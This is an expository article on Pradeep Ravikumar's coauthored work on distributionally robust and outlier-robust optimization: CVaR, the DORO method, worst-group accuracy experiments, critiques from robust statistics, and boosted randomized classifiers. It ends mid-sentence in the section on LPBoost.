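# Pradeep Ravikumar's work on distributionally robust and outlier-robust optimization

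## Worst-group performance and distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a machine-learning model to perform well on the worst of a set of plausible data distributions, rather than only on the distribution that produced the training data. It is used mainly for models that are accurate on average but do poorly on a minority of cases, such as a speech recognizer that fails on an uncommon accent. Pradeep Ravikumar, a professor in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, has coauthored three linked papers on the subject.

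Runtian Zhai, Chen Dan, J. Zico Kolter and Ravikumar wrote all three of these papers. *DORO* (2021) is about how outliers harm DRO. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), written with Arun Sai Suggala, is about accuracy on the samples where a model does worst. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) is about why many methods of this kind end up with the same result as ordinary training.

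Ravikumar had worked on both halves of the problem, outliers and tails, before. For outliers, *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) fits models to contaminated data by replacing the plain average of the gradients at each training step with an average that a few bad samples cannot shift much. For tails, *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning* (Khim, Leqi and colleagues, 2020) studies objectives that weight each loss by its rank among all the losses, and bounds how far an objective's value on a sample can be from its true value. *Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) applies a worst-case objective to data in which some classes are rare.

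### Average loss and the worst-served group

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training samples:

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every sample has weight $1/n$, so a group's influence on the result is proportional to its size.

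For example, the task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to tell whether the person pictured has blond hair. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (about 0.85%) show blond men. A model could get every one of them wrong and still be right on more than 99% of the training images. By the counts in the DORO paper, only about 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, so treating a male face as evidence against blond hair is a shortcut that will usually give the right answer.

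In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided CelebA into four groups by hair color and gender and trained a standard image network on it with empirical risk minimization (ERM). Its accuracy on new images was 94.8% on average but only 41.1% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

The trouble becomes acute under subpopulation shift, where the test data come from one group within the training population, or from the same groups in other proportions. Suppose there are $K$ groups and write $P_k$ for the distribution of the data within group $k$. The worst-group risk is the largest of the expected losses on the groups:

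$$\mathcal R_{\max}(f)=\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \mathbb E_{P_k}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

A model with a low worst-group risk is safe under any change in the proportions, because the risk on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group risks and cannot exceed the largest of them. (Worst-group accuracy is the same idea with accuracy in place of loss, and the minimum in place of the maximum.)

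Unequal performance can also reinforce itself. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated a service that retrains on its current users' data. Users who encountered more errors were more likely to leave. Two groups began with equal numbers and nearly equal accuracy. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, ERM then favored the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

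### Methods that use group labels

How to lower the worst-group risk depends on whether the training set has group labels, meaning a record of which group each sample belongs to. If it does, the simplest remedy is importance weighting. A sample from group $k$, which has $n_k$ members, gets the fixed weight

$$q_i=\frac{1}{K\,n_k},$$

so that each group has a total weight of $1/K$ whatever its size. With the four CelebA groups, each picture of a blond man then counts about 29 times as much as under ERM.

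Importance weighting minimizes the plain average of the group risks, which is not the same as the largest one. Some groups are harder than others, and equal weight doesn't give them equal loss. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, goes after the maximum directly by letting the weights move during training. Each group has a weight $g_k$, which it shares equally among its members, so that $q_i=g_k/n_k$. In the notation of the reweighting paper, the rule at step $t$ is

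$$g_k^{(t)}\ \propto\ g_k^{(t-1)}\exp\!\big(\nu\,\hat{\mathcal R}_k(f^{(t-1)})\big),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal R}_k$ is the current average loss on group $k$ and $\nu$ a small positive step size. After each update the algorithm rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and then moves the model a step toward lower weighted loss. Take two groups that start with equal weight, a gap of 1 between their losses, and $\nu=0.1$. If the gap persisted for twenty steps, the group with the higher loss would have about seven times the weight of the other. As its loss falls, its weight stops growing.

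Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods after tuning the regularization and stopping time of each. Without this tuning, a large network can fit every training sample, and the advantage of reweighting can disappear. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% for ERM, 83.3% for importance weighting and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model must say whether one follows from or contradicts the other, importance weighting did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Inverse group size is therefore only a rule of thumb for choosing weights. Better fixed weights may exist, since Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses some fixed weighting always has the DRO solution among its minimizers. But finding that weighting means solving the DRO problem first. For the non-convex losses of neural networks, they gave a small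 example in which no fixed weighting works.

### The worst case over nearby distributions

Often there are no group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that many services never ask their users for demographic information, and that it may not be clear in advance which groups need protection. One can still prepare for any group of a certain size, by asking how bad the loss could get if the data distribution moved a limited distance in the least favorable direction. That is the general form of DRO. For a training distribution $P$, the DRO risk is

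$$\mathcal R_{D,\rho}(f;P)=\sup_{Q\ll P}\big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(f(x),y)] : D(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho\big\}.$$

The supremum is over distributions $Q$. The condition $Q\ll P$ means that $Q$ can reweight outcomes that occur under $P$ but cannot introduce any that have probability zero under $P$. The divergence $D$ measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$, and the radius $\rho$ limits that difference. The goal of training is to find the model with the lowest DRO risk.

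Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the instance that matters most in Ravikumar's papers. It comes from a hard cap on the change: $Q$ may raise the probability of anything by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$, where the tail fraction $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. On a training set of $n$ samples this means

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f)=\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

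This sum is largest when the highest losses get their full permitted weight until the weights add up to one. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, CVaR is therefore the average of the $\alpha n$ highest losses.

Suppose a model has these losses on ten samples: 5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, and five of 0.2. The mean, which ERM minimizes, is 1.0. At $\alpha=0.2$ the cap on each weight is $1/(0.2\times10)=0.5$. The worst case puts half the weight on the loss of 5 and half on the loss of 2, so CVaR is 3.5, and the other eight samples have no effect on it. As $\alpha$ rises toward 1, CVaR falls to the mean, and at $\alpha=0.1$ it is the highest loss.

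For training there is a more convenient expression, the dual form, which replaces the search over weights by a search over one number $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f;P)=\inf_{\eta\in\mathbb R}\Big\{\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell(f(x),y)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\Big\}.$$

The number $\eta$ is a threshold, and $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, or zero if the loss is below it. $\mathbb E_P$ averages these excesses over all the data, including the zeros. Since the tail is a share $\alpha$ of the data, dividing by $\alpha$ gives the average excess over the tail alone, and adding $\eta$ turns that into the average tail loss. The best threshold is the level that a share $\alpha$ of the losses exceeds. A lower $\eta$ increases the total because too many samples contribute an excess, each magnified by $1/\alpha$, while a higher one increases it because the final $+\,\eta$ grows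 by more than the excess term shrinks.

This holds for the ten losses. With $\eta=2$, only the loss of 5 exceeds the threshold, by 3. The average excess is 0.3, dividing by 0.2 gives 1.5, and adding 2 gives 3.5. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same value, while $\eta=0$ gives 5 and $\eta=3$ gives 4. The expression is useful in practice because it is an ordinary average over the training distribution. A program can find $\eta$ for the current losses and then take a gradient step without group labels.

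The other common instance is $\chi^2$-DRO (chi-square DRO), which Hashimoto and colleagues used. It has no hard cap. Its divergence is half the average squared change in relative weight,

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_P\Big[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\Big)^2\Big],$$

and the usual radius is $\rho=\frac12(\frac1\alpha-1)^2$. The dual form is similar to that of CVaR but squares the excesses, so extreme losses count for more. At $\alpha=0.2$ the radius is 8. On the ten samples, moving all the weight to the loss of 5 costs a divergence of only 4.5, so the $\chi^2$-DRO risk is 5. This is a generous radius: moving all the weight to a group that makes up a fifth of the data costs a divergence of only 2.

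### The bound on worst-group risk and its slack

CVaR contains no mention of groups, yet it limits the loss on each of them. Take a group that makes up a share $p_k$ of the population, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the smallest group, so that $p_k\ge\alpha$. To get from the whole population to this group alone, multiply the weight of its members by $1/p_k$ and everyone else's by zero. Since $1/p_k\le1/\alpha$, this stays within the cap. The group's own distribution $P_k$ is therefore one of the distributions over which CVaR takes its maximum, and the maximum cannot be smaller than the loss on $P_k$. The same holds for every group, so

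$$\mathcal R_{\max}(f;P)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f;P)\ \le\ \mathcal R_{\chi^2,\rho}(f;P).$$

Zhai and colleagues prove both inequalities in the DORO paper. The right-hand inequality requires $\alpha\le\frac12$, which always holds if there are at least two groups and they do not overlap. The only fact used about the groups is the size of the smallest. For CelebA, $\alpha$ would be about 0.0085, giving a tail of 1,387 images, each with up to 117 times its ordinary weight.

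CVaR averages over the samples with the highest losses, whichever group they come from, so the bound does not guarantee that those 1,387 images show blond men. The images need not form any group that someone would recognize or care about, and might, for example, be blurred photographs from all four groups.

If the minority group in the ten-sample example consists of the two samples with losses 1 and 0.5, its average loss is 0.75. The other eight average about 1.06, so that is the worst-group risk, far below the CVaR of 3.5. A second model has a loss of 2 on both minority samples and 0.5 on each of the rest. Its CVaR is 2, much lower than the first model's, but its worst-group risk is also 2, nearly double the first model's. Choosing between them by CVaR would therefore pick the model with the higher worst-group risk, although the bound holds for both. Zhai and colleagues give this as the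 reason that picking the model with the lowest CVaR on validation data is a poor strategy.

According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the bound is tight if everyone within a group has about the same loss, because the tail then coincides with the worst group. It is loosest if a group with low average loss has its own high-loss tail about as large as the smallest group, because DRO then upweights people whose group needed no help. The choice of loss also matters. With the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one), CVaR gives a deterministic classifier no advantage over ERM.

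The method can be useful even though the bound is loose. Hashimoto and colleagues trained text-autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and had 1,000 crowd workers type out tweets with them and rate the experience. They then used the answers to simulate how the user base would develop. For the African-American English group, $\chi^2$-DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and the share of users who stayed from 0.70 to 0.85, while the other group did slightly worse. This is a favorable case for the method because dialect plausibly accounts for much of the difference in loss.

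They advised against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the minority that DRO picks out may not be the one that has historically faced discrimination. They also noted that a sample with a corrupted label looks much like a member of a neglected group, because both have high losses, and left open whether one algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

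## Outliers and the DORO method

On CelebA, DRO gives more weight to a photo of a blond man that the model misclassifies, as intended. But it also gives more weight to a photo of a dark-haired woman mislabeled "blond", which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. More training doesn't solve this, because the better the model gets at recognizing hair color, the higher its loss on the wrong label.

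Zhai and colleagues took up the question Hashimoto and colleagues left open, and began by measuring how much harm outliers do. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 samples with ERM, with CVaR and with $\chi^2$-DRO, and tracked its accuracy on four overlapping groups (white, other races, male, female). Both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so a failure of optimization doesn't explain the jumps.

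The team then cleaned the data by training a model with ERM, removing the 200 samples with the highest loss, and retraining from scratch on the rest. Five rounds removed 1,000 samples. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became stable, and Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), adds that they also outperformed ERM. When the team flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned set, ERM got only slightly worse, but the DRO methods became poor and erratic again.

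The label flipping is the stronger evidence because the experimenters knew they had added errors. The cleaning shows only that high-loss samples cause problems, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some outliers and removed some good samples. It probably did remove good samples, since models get only about 69% of COMPAS cases right. That would mean about 1,500 errors on a set of this size, and many of those are presumably accurate records of people who did something hard to predict.

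### The DORO risk and the algorithm

To state the problem precisely, Zhai and colleagues use Huber's contamination model, a standard tool of robust statistics (the study of estimation from partly bad data):

$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon\tilde P,\qquad 0<\epsilon<\tfrac12.$$

Here $P$ is the clean distribution, $\tilde P$ is an arbitrary distribution of outliers, and $\epsilon$ is the contamination level. The goal is to use samples from $P_{\text{train}}$ to achieve a low worst-group risk on $P$.

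Their method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), minimizes

$$\mathcal R_{D,\rho,\epsilon}(f;P_{\text{train}})=\inf_{P'}\big\{\mathcal R_{D,\rho}(f;P'):\ P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon\tilde P'\ \text{for some }\tilde P'\big\}.$$

The DORO risk is the lowest DRO risk that can be obtained by discarding a share $\epsilon$ of the training distribution. Discarding the samples with the highest losses gives this minimum, so CVaR-DORO ignores those samples and averages over the next worst. The user has to guess $\epsilon$, and the theory requires the guess to be at least the true share of outliers. It can be higher because some clean data can count as part of the discarded share.

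In practice the algorithm works on small batches of data:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ training samples and compute their losses under the current model.
2. Sort the losses and drop the $\lfloor\epsilon n\rfloor$ highest.
3. Compute the DRO loss of the remaining samples by finding the threshold $\eta$ that minimizes the dual form. For CVaR this means minimizing $\frac{1}{\alpha(n-\lfloor\epsilon n\rfloor)}\sum(\ell_i-\eta)_+ +\eta$, where the sum runs over the samples that remain.
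4. With $\eta$ fixed, change the model by one gradient step that lowers this loss, and draw the next batch.

The main CVaR-DORO run on CelebA used batches of 400 images, with $\epsilon=0.005$ and $\alpha=0.2$. In each batch, the algorithm dropped the 2 images with the highest loss and trained on roughly the 80 highest-loss images among the other 398. A dropped image stays in the dataset and can be used in a later batch if its loss is no longer among the highest. The cleaning procedure on COMPAS, by contrast, required repeated retraining and would not work on streaming data.

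In the earlier example with ten losses (5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five of 0.2), setting $\epsilon=0.1$ drops the loss of 5. With $\alpha=0.2$, the tail consists of 1.8 of the remaining nine samples, and its average loss is $(2+0.8\times1)/1.8\approx1.56$, down from a CVaR of 3.5. The $\chi^2$-DRO risk falls from 5 to 2. These lower figures are a better guide to how the model treats real groups if the loss of 5 came from a wrong label, but if it came from a member of a neglected group, DORO has discarded evidence that the model does badly on that group.

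### Guarantees and their limits

The main theorem concerns the model $\hat f$ that minimizes the DORO risk on the contaminated data. It bounds how much worse $\hat f$ is, on clean data, than the best available model. The bound depends on how common extreme losses are among the clean data, as measured by $\sigma_{2k}=\mathbb E_P[\ell^{2k}]^{1/2k}$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat f;P)-\inf_f\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f;P)\ \le\ C\,\sigma_{2k}\,\epsilon^{1-\frac1{2k}},$$

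$$\mathcal R_{\chi^2,\rho}(\hat f;P)-\inf_f\mathcal R_{\chi^2,\rho}(f;P)\ \le\ C'\sigma_{2k}\,\epsilon^{\frac12-\frac1{2k}}\quad(k>1).$$

The factor $C$ depends on $\alpha$ and $k$, and $C'$ depends on $\rho$ and $k$. When $k=2$, reducing the outliers to one sixteenth as many lowers the CVaR bound to an eighth of its original value, but the $\chi^2$ bound only to half. This is consistent with extreme losses having more influence in $\chi^2$-DRO.

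The proof bounds the DORO risk from above and below. The clean distribution $P$ is one of the candidates $P'$, so a model's DORO risk can't exceed its DRO risk on $P$. The probabilities that $P$ and any candidate give to an event differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. Distributions this close have similar DRO risks if extreme losses are rare, so the DORO risk can't be much lower than the DRO risk on $P$ either.

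Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a better rate under these assumptions. A small version of their argument uses ten samples, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. Model A has a loss of 0 on nine samples and 4 on the tenth. Model B has a loss of 1 on all ten. If the tenth sample is an outlier, A's CVaR on the clean data is 0 and B's is 1. If the tenth sample is genuine, A's CVaR is the average of its two highest losses, 4 and 0, which is 2, while B's is still 1. The data are the same in both cases, so whichever model the learner picks, its CVaR could be 1 higher than the other's, and more data of the same kind would not help.

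In the general proof, the rare samples make up a share $\epsilon$ of the data and model A has a loss of $M$ on them, so the unavoidable error is $M\epsilon/(2\alpha)$. Setting $M$ to the largest value that the limit on extreme losses permits, $\sigma_{2k}\,\epsilon^{-1/2k}$, gives an error proportional to $\epsilon^{1-1/2k}$, which matches the upper bound. A similar construction covers $\chi^2$-DRO. As with the blond man and the mislabeled woman, it is impossible to tell from the tenth sample's loss alone whether it is a genuine rare sample or an outlier.

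One more theorem links the DORO risk to groups. If $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group and $\mathbb E_P[\ell^2]\le\sigma^2$ for every model, then

$$\mathcal R_{\max}(f;P)\ \le\ \max\Big\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}(f;P_{\text{train}}),\ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the CVaR-DORO risk. So the worst-group risk is at most three times the DORO risk, unless the second term is larger.

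That exception is serious because, under the same assumption, the average loss on a group with share $\alpha$ cannot exceed $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$ for any model (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The theorem adds to this only if its second term is the smaller of the two, which requires $\epsilon$ to be below roughly $\alpha/9$. On CelebA, blond men make up 0.85% of the training set, so $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.1%, but the experiments used 0.5% and 1%.

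### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, on CelebA and on CivilComments-Wilds, a set of 269,038 online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. They defined sixteen overlapping groups on CelebA by combining eight attributes, such as "male", "old" and "wavy hair", with the two hair-color classes. The figures are therefore not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who used four groups. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

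| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | $\chi^2$-DRO | $\chi^2$-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO beat the corresponding DRO method in all six comparisons, though not always by much. The clearest gain is on CelebA, where the 95% confidence intervals for CVaR and CVaR-DORO just fail to overlap. With $\chi^2$ on the same dataset, the gain is half a point, well within the uncertainty. The intervals also overlap on CivilComments, and on COMPAS all the results are within two points of each other.

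On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.0% with ERM to 82.8% with CVaR and 92.9% with CVaR-DORO. CVaR-DORO, which dropped two images per batch, thus recovered most of the accuracy that CVaR had lost, though the two runs also differed in $\alpha$ (0.1 for CVaR and 0.2 for CVaR-DORO). Zhai and colleagues write that DORO improves both average and worst-group accuracy on all datasets, but $\chi^2$-DORO had a lower average accuracy on CelebA than $\chi^2$-DRO (82.2% against 83.9%).

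DORO also made training steadier, as measured by how much test accuracy on CelebA varied between epochs (passes through the training data). The standard deviation of average accuracy fell from 11.5 points with CVaR to 4.0 with CVaR-DORO, and from 8.9 with $\chi^2$-DRO to 1.6 with $\chi^2$-DORO. Worst-group accuracy remained volatile. Its standard deviation fell from 21.5 to 16.8 for the CVaR methods and from 19.1 to 13.0 for the $\chi^2$ methods, compared with 8.6 for ERM.

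### Where group labels came back in

With swings this large, the choice of which epoch's model to keep matters a great deal. Zhai and colleagues kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and they also chose $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ by worst-group accuracy. They therefore used group labels to make these choices, although the training algorithm did not use them.

They also reported results without group labels in validation. On CelebA, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.2% with group labels to 45.4% when they chose the model with the best average accuracy. It was 41.3% when they chose by lowest CVaR-DORO risk and 39.8% by lowest CVaR. ERM scored between 44.5% and 45.8% under the same three rules, slightly better than CVaR-DORO, and $\chi^2$-DORO did not get above 30%.

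Zhai and colleagues conclude that DRO and DORO need better model selection rules, and leave finding them as an open question. They add that no rule can be provably better than selecting by average accuracy without some assumption about the groups. Their call for better rules is fair, since the candidates clearly included good models. Still, someone with no group labels would have gained nothing from DORO on CelebA with any of the rules tested.

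DORO needs an $\epsilon$ that is large enough to cover the outliers but small compared with the smallest group, and there may be no such value. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell as $\epsilon$ increased, with the best result at 0.005, and Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. They did not inspect labels to check this. For $\chi^2$-DORO in the table and for the stability measurements, they used an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, which is larger than the 0.85% share of blond men. At that setting, the algorithm drops 4 images from a batch of 400, which contains 3.4 blond men on average. If the blond men had the highest losses, it could drop all of them from a typical batch. The experiments don't record which images the algorithm dropped, so they don't show whether this happened.

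### The critique from robust statistics

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, credit DORO with treating bad training data and later distribution shift as separate problems, as they do themselves. They object that the theorems concern the exact minimizer of the DORO risk, while there is no proof that the algorithm gets close to that minimizer, or how long it would take. Zhai and colleagues had said much the same, writing that the minimizer is generally difficult to find for neural networks and that a trimming method with convergence proofs for a few simple problems had inspired their algorithm.

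Li and colleagues also give an example where the algorithm fails. The task is to estimate the center of a cloud of points, which is a special case of CVaR-DORO with $\alpha=1$ and squared distance as the loss. Here the algorithm repeatedly drops the points farthest from its current estimate and moves toward the average of the rest. Suppose the clean points follow a standard normal distribution around zero in 10,000 dimensions. Nearly all of them lie about 100 units from the center, because many small deviations add up. The outliers make up 10% of the data and all sit at one spot, also 100 units from the center.

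The algorithm starts at the plain average, which is 10 units off center in the direction of the outliers. The outliers are 90 units from this average, and the clean points are about 100.5. Because the clean points are farther away, the algorithm drops some of them and keeps all the outliers, which increases the error from 10 units to about 11.

The problem seems to lie in the objective as well as the algorithm. The mean squared distance to the kept points is about 9,850 at the displaced estimate and about 9,970 at the true center, so an exact minimizer of the DORO risk would also be off center. This is consistent with the theorem, whose error bound is proportional to $\sigma_{2k}$, because $\sigma_2$ is about 10,000 in this example. The bound is therefore weak for such a loss in high dimensions.

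A further objection concerns the rates. For center estimation with $k=1$, the theorem allows an excess loss of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, which corresponds to a distance of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$ from the true center. Li and colleagues point out that existing estimators achieve $\epsilon^{3/4}$ under a comparable assumption on the data. With 1% outliers, and ignoring constants, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.32. This need not contradict the optimality proof of Zhai and colleagues, because their lower bound is for a worst case in which the learner knows only a limit on the losses, whereas a good estimator of a center also uses the positions of the points.

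### Other ways to model outliers

Li and colleagues' own method does have a guarantee, with an error of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ and a polynomial running time. It covers linear models with convex losses, so it could not replace DORO on the image and language networks above. It also protects against a different kind of shift, defined by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The worst case can therefore include inputs that never occur in training. To resist outliers, the method replaces an average inside each update with a robust one, much as Prasad and colleagues did with gradients.

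Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee had proposed an outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO in 2023. It ignores a share $\epsilon$ of the probability mass when measuring the distance between distributions, and optimizes for the worst distribution within the permitted distance. According to Li and colleagues, when the permitted shift shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of CVaR, which does the opposite of trimming by giving more weight to the samples with the highest losses. They consider the method better suited to outliers in the test data.

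*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) takes a more direct approach to distinguishing a neglected group from a set of mistakes. JTT, like CVaR, gives high-loss samples more weight. In an experiment on synthetic data with some wrong labels, it mainly picked out the mislabeled points, and the model memorized them. The paper proposes limiting the worst case to groups with a simple description, such as "blond men", which excludes a random scatter of wrong labels. This replaces DORO's assumption about the number of outliers with an assumption about what real groups look like, and it would presumably offer less protection if the labeling errors followed a simple pattern.

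Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extended CVaR-DORO to models that predict the time until an event such as death. In these models, the loss on one patient depends on the other patients, so DORO's sorting step no longer solves the problem. Kim, Jo and Chae adjusted the weights gradually instead. They chose the settings using the tail loss on validation data, without group labels.

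On breast-cancer data with artificially corrupted survival times, their linear model ordered 61% of patient pairs correctly in the worst group, compared with 57% for $\chi^2$-DRO and 50% for a standard model. On a second dataset, the three models scored within about a point of each other. They did not use DORO as a baseline. In their simulation, the minority made up 8% of the training data and the outliers 2%. They set $\epsilon$ to 5%, so the trimmed share could hold every outlier but not the whole minority.

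## Tail accuracy and randomized classifiers

The DRO and DORO experiments trained models on smooth losses, which grow gradually as a prediction gets worse, and then reported accuracy. Someone who cares about accuracy in the tail might prefer to minimize the CVaR of the zero-one loss, which counts errors. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai and colleagues prove that this gains nothing for a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same answer to the same input. They also show that a classifier that picks one of several models at random can do better.

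### Why the most accurate model has the best tail

Suppose a deterministic classifier gets a share $e$ of the samples wrong. If $e\ge\alpha$, there are enough errors to fill the whole tail, and CVaR is 1. If $e<\alpha$, the tail contains all the errors plus some correct answers, and its average loss is $e/\alpha$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f)=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{e}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

Lowering a model's error rate never raises its CVaR, so the most accurate model also has the lowest CVaR for any $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, most models tie. For CelebA, $\alpha$ is 0.0085, so every model with an error rate above 0.85% has a CVaR of 1, including the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues.

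An earlier version of the result covers $\chi^2$-DRO and other methods that limit the shift by a divergence of the same family. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that the worst-case error rate increases with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 1. This is because the worst-case shift can only move weight from correct answers to wrong ones, and the amount it can move depends only on how many answers are wrong.

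Neither proof covers the losses that people use in training. Neural networks need a surrogate, a smooth stand-in for the zero-one loss, and the model with the lowest worst-case surrogate loss need not be the most accurate one. Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the worst-case objective still leads to the ordinary best classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input. They also prove that with limited data, training on the worst case is equivalent to ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to samples with high losses. In the dual form of CVaR, the steeper loss is $(\ell-\eta)_+/\alpha$, with $\eta$ at its best value, and training minimizes its average. Hu and colleagues argue that the steeper loss mostly makes a classifier more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments with linear models, DRO had a higher average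 error than ERM on all eight datasets.

The proofs also do not cover accuracy on actual groups, and the CelebA results in the DORO paper show that a model with a lower zero-one CVaR can be less accurate on those groups. At $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR-trained model had a zero-one CVaR of 1, the worst possible value, because more than a tenth of its answers were wrong. ERM had a zero-one CVaR of 0.5 but was less accurate on the worst group.

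*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes this CVaR of individual losses from the CVaR of subgroups' average losses, which does give a worst-case subpopulation risk. The negative result does not apply to fixed groups, because all members of a group must get the same weight, so the worst-case weighting cannot put extra weight on the errors alone. Hu and colleagues based a method on this that, like Group DRO, needs group labels. On the Adult census dataset, with the two classes as groups, it cut the error under the worst class proportions from 30.4% to 19.1%, while average error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

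### What a random choice of model changes

A randomized classifier holds several models and draws one for each prediction. Its loss on a sample is the probability of a wrong answer, which can be any number between 0 and 1, so the proof above no longer applies.

Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with five models, each 90% accurate, where at least four of the five classify every sample correctly. With ten samples, each model misclassifies one, and no two models misclassify the same one. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha=0.1$. A classifier that draws one of the five with equal probability has an expected loss of 0.2 on five samples and 0 on the others. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but its CVaR is 0.2. At $\alpha=0.5$ it has no advantage, because the single models also have a CVaR of 0.2.

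The lower CVaR also makes the bound on group accuracy useful again. A CVaR of 0.2 at $\alpha=0.1$ means that any group making up at least a tenth of the data gets a correct answer at least 80% of the time on average. The single model's bound doesn't rule out a group that gets only wrong answers.

But the example is a weak argument for randomness, because a deterministic majority vote of the same five models would make no errors. The vote has the best tail only because it is the most accurate classifier available, as the negative result implies. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) states that votes tend to help when each model is wrong less than half the time and the models' errors are independent or tend not to coincide.

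Randomness is needed when no vote can separate the cases. Suppose ten loan applicants have identical records, and six of them will repay. A deterministic classifier must treat all ten alike, so its best option is to approve them all, which gives four errors and a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha=0.4$. Flipping a coin for each applicant gives everyone a loss of 0.5, which lowers CVaR to 0.5 but raises the average error from 0.4 to 0.5. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which randomness also improves average accuracy. The example requires equal approval rates across groups, and the only deterministic classifiers that comply are "always yes" and "always no", each wrong half the time. A randomized classifier meets the same requirement with an error of 3/8.

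### Boosting as a game

Finding a good randomized classifier requires models that fail on different samples. Boosting, a classical technique for building ensembles, produces them by training each new model with extra weight on the samples that earlier models got wrong.

Let $\ell_i^t$ be 1 if model $t$ is wrong on sample $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\lambda_t$ be the probability of drawing model $t$. The probability of an error on sample $i$ is then $L_i=\sum_t\lambda_t\ell_i^t$. Choosing the $\lambda_t$ to minimize CVaR is a game against an opponent who chooses the sample weights $w_i$, each at most $1/(\alpha n)$. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it doesn't matter who moves first:

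$$\min_\lambda\max_w\sum_i w_iL_i\;=\;\max_w\min_t\sum_i w_i\ell_i^t.$$

The left side is the lowest CVaR that any mixture of the models can reach. The right side is the highest error that the opponent can force on every model at once. With the five models above, the opponent's best move is to spread the weight evenly over the five samples that some model misses. Every model then has a weighted error of 0.2, so no mixture can do better than 0.2. A learner can therefore aim to find, for each permitted weighting, a model with a weighted error of at most $g$, because some mixture then has a CVaR of at most $g$.

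LPBoost, a boosting algorithm that Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor published in 2002, already solves this problem in another form. It looks for a mixture in which the probability of a correct answer, $1-L_i$, reaches a high level $\rho$ on most samples, with a penalty for each sample that falls short:

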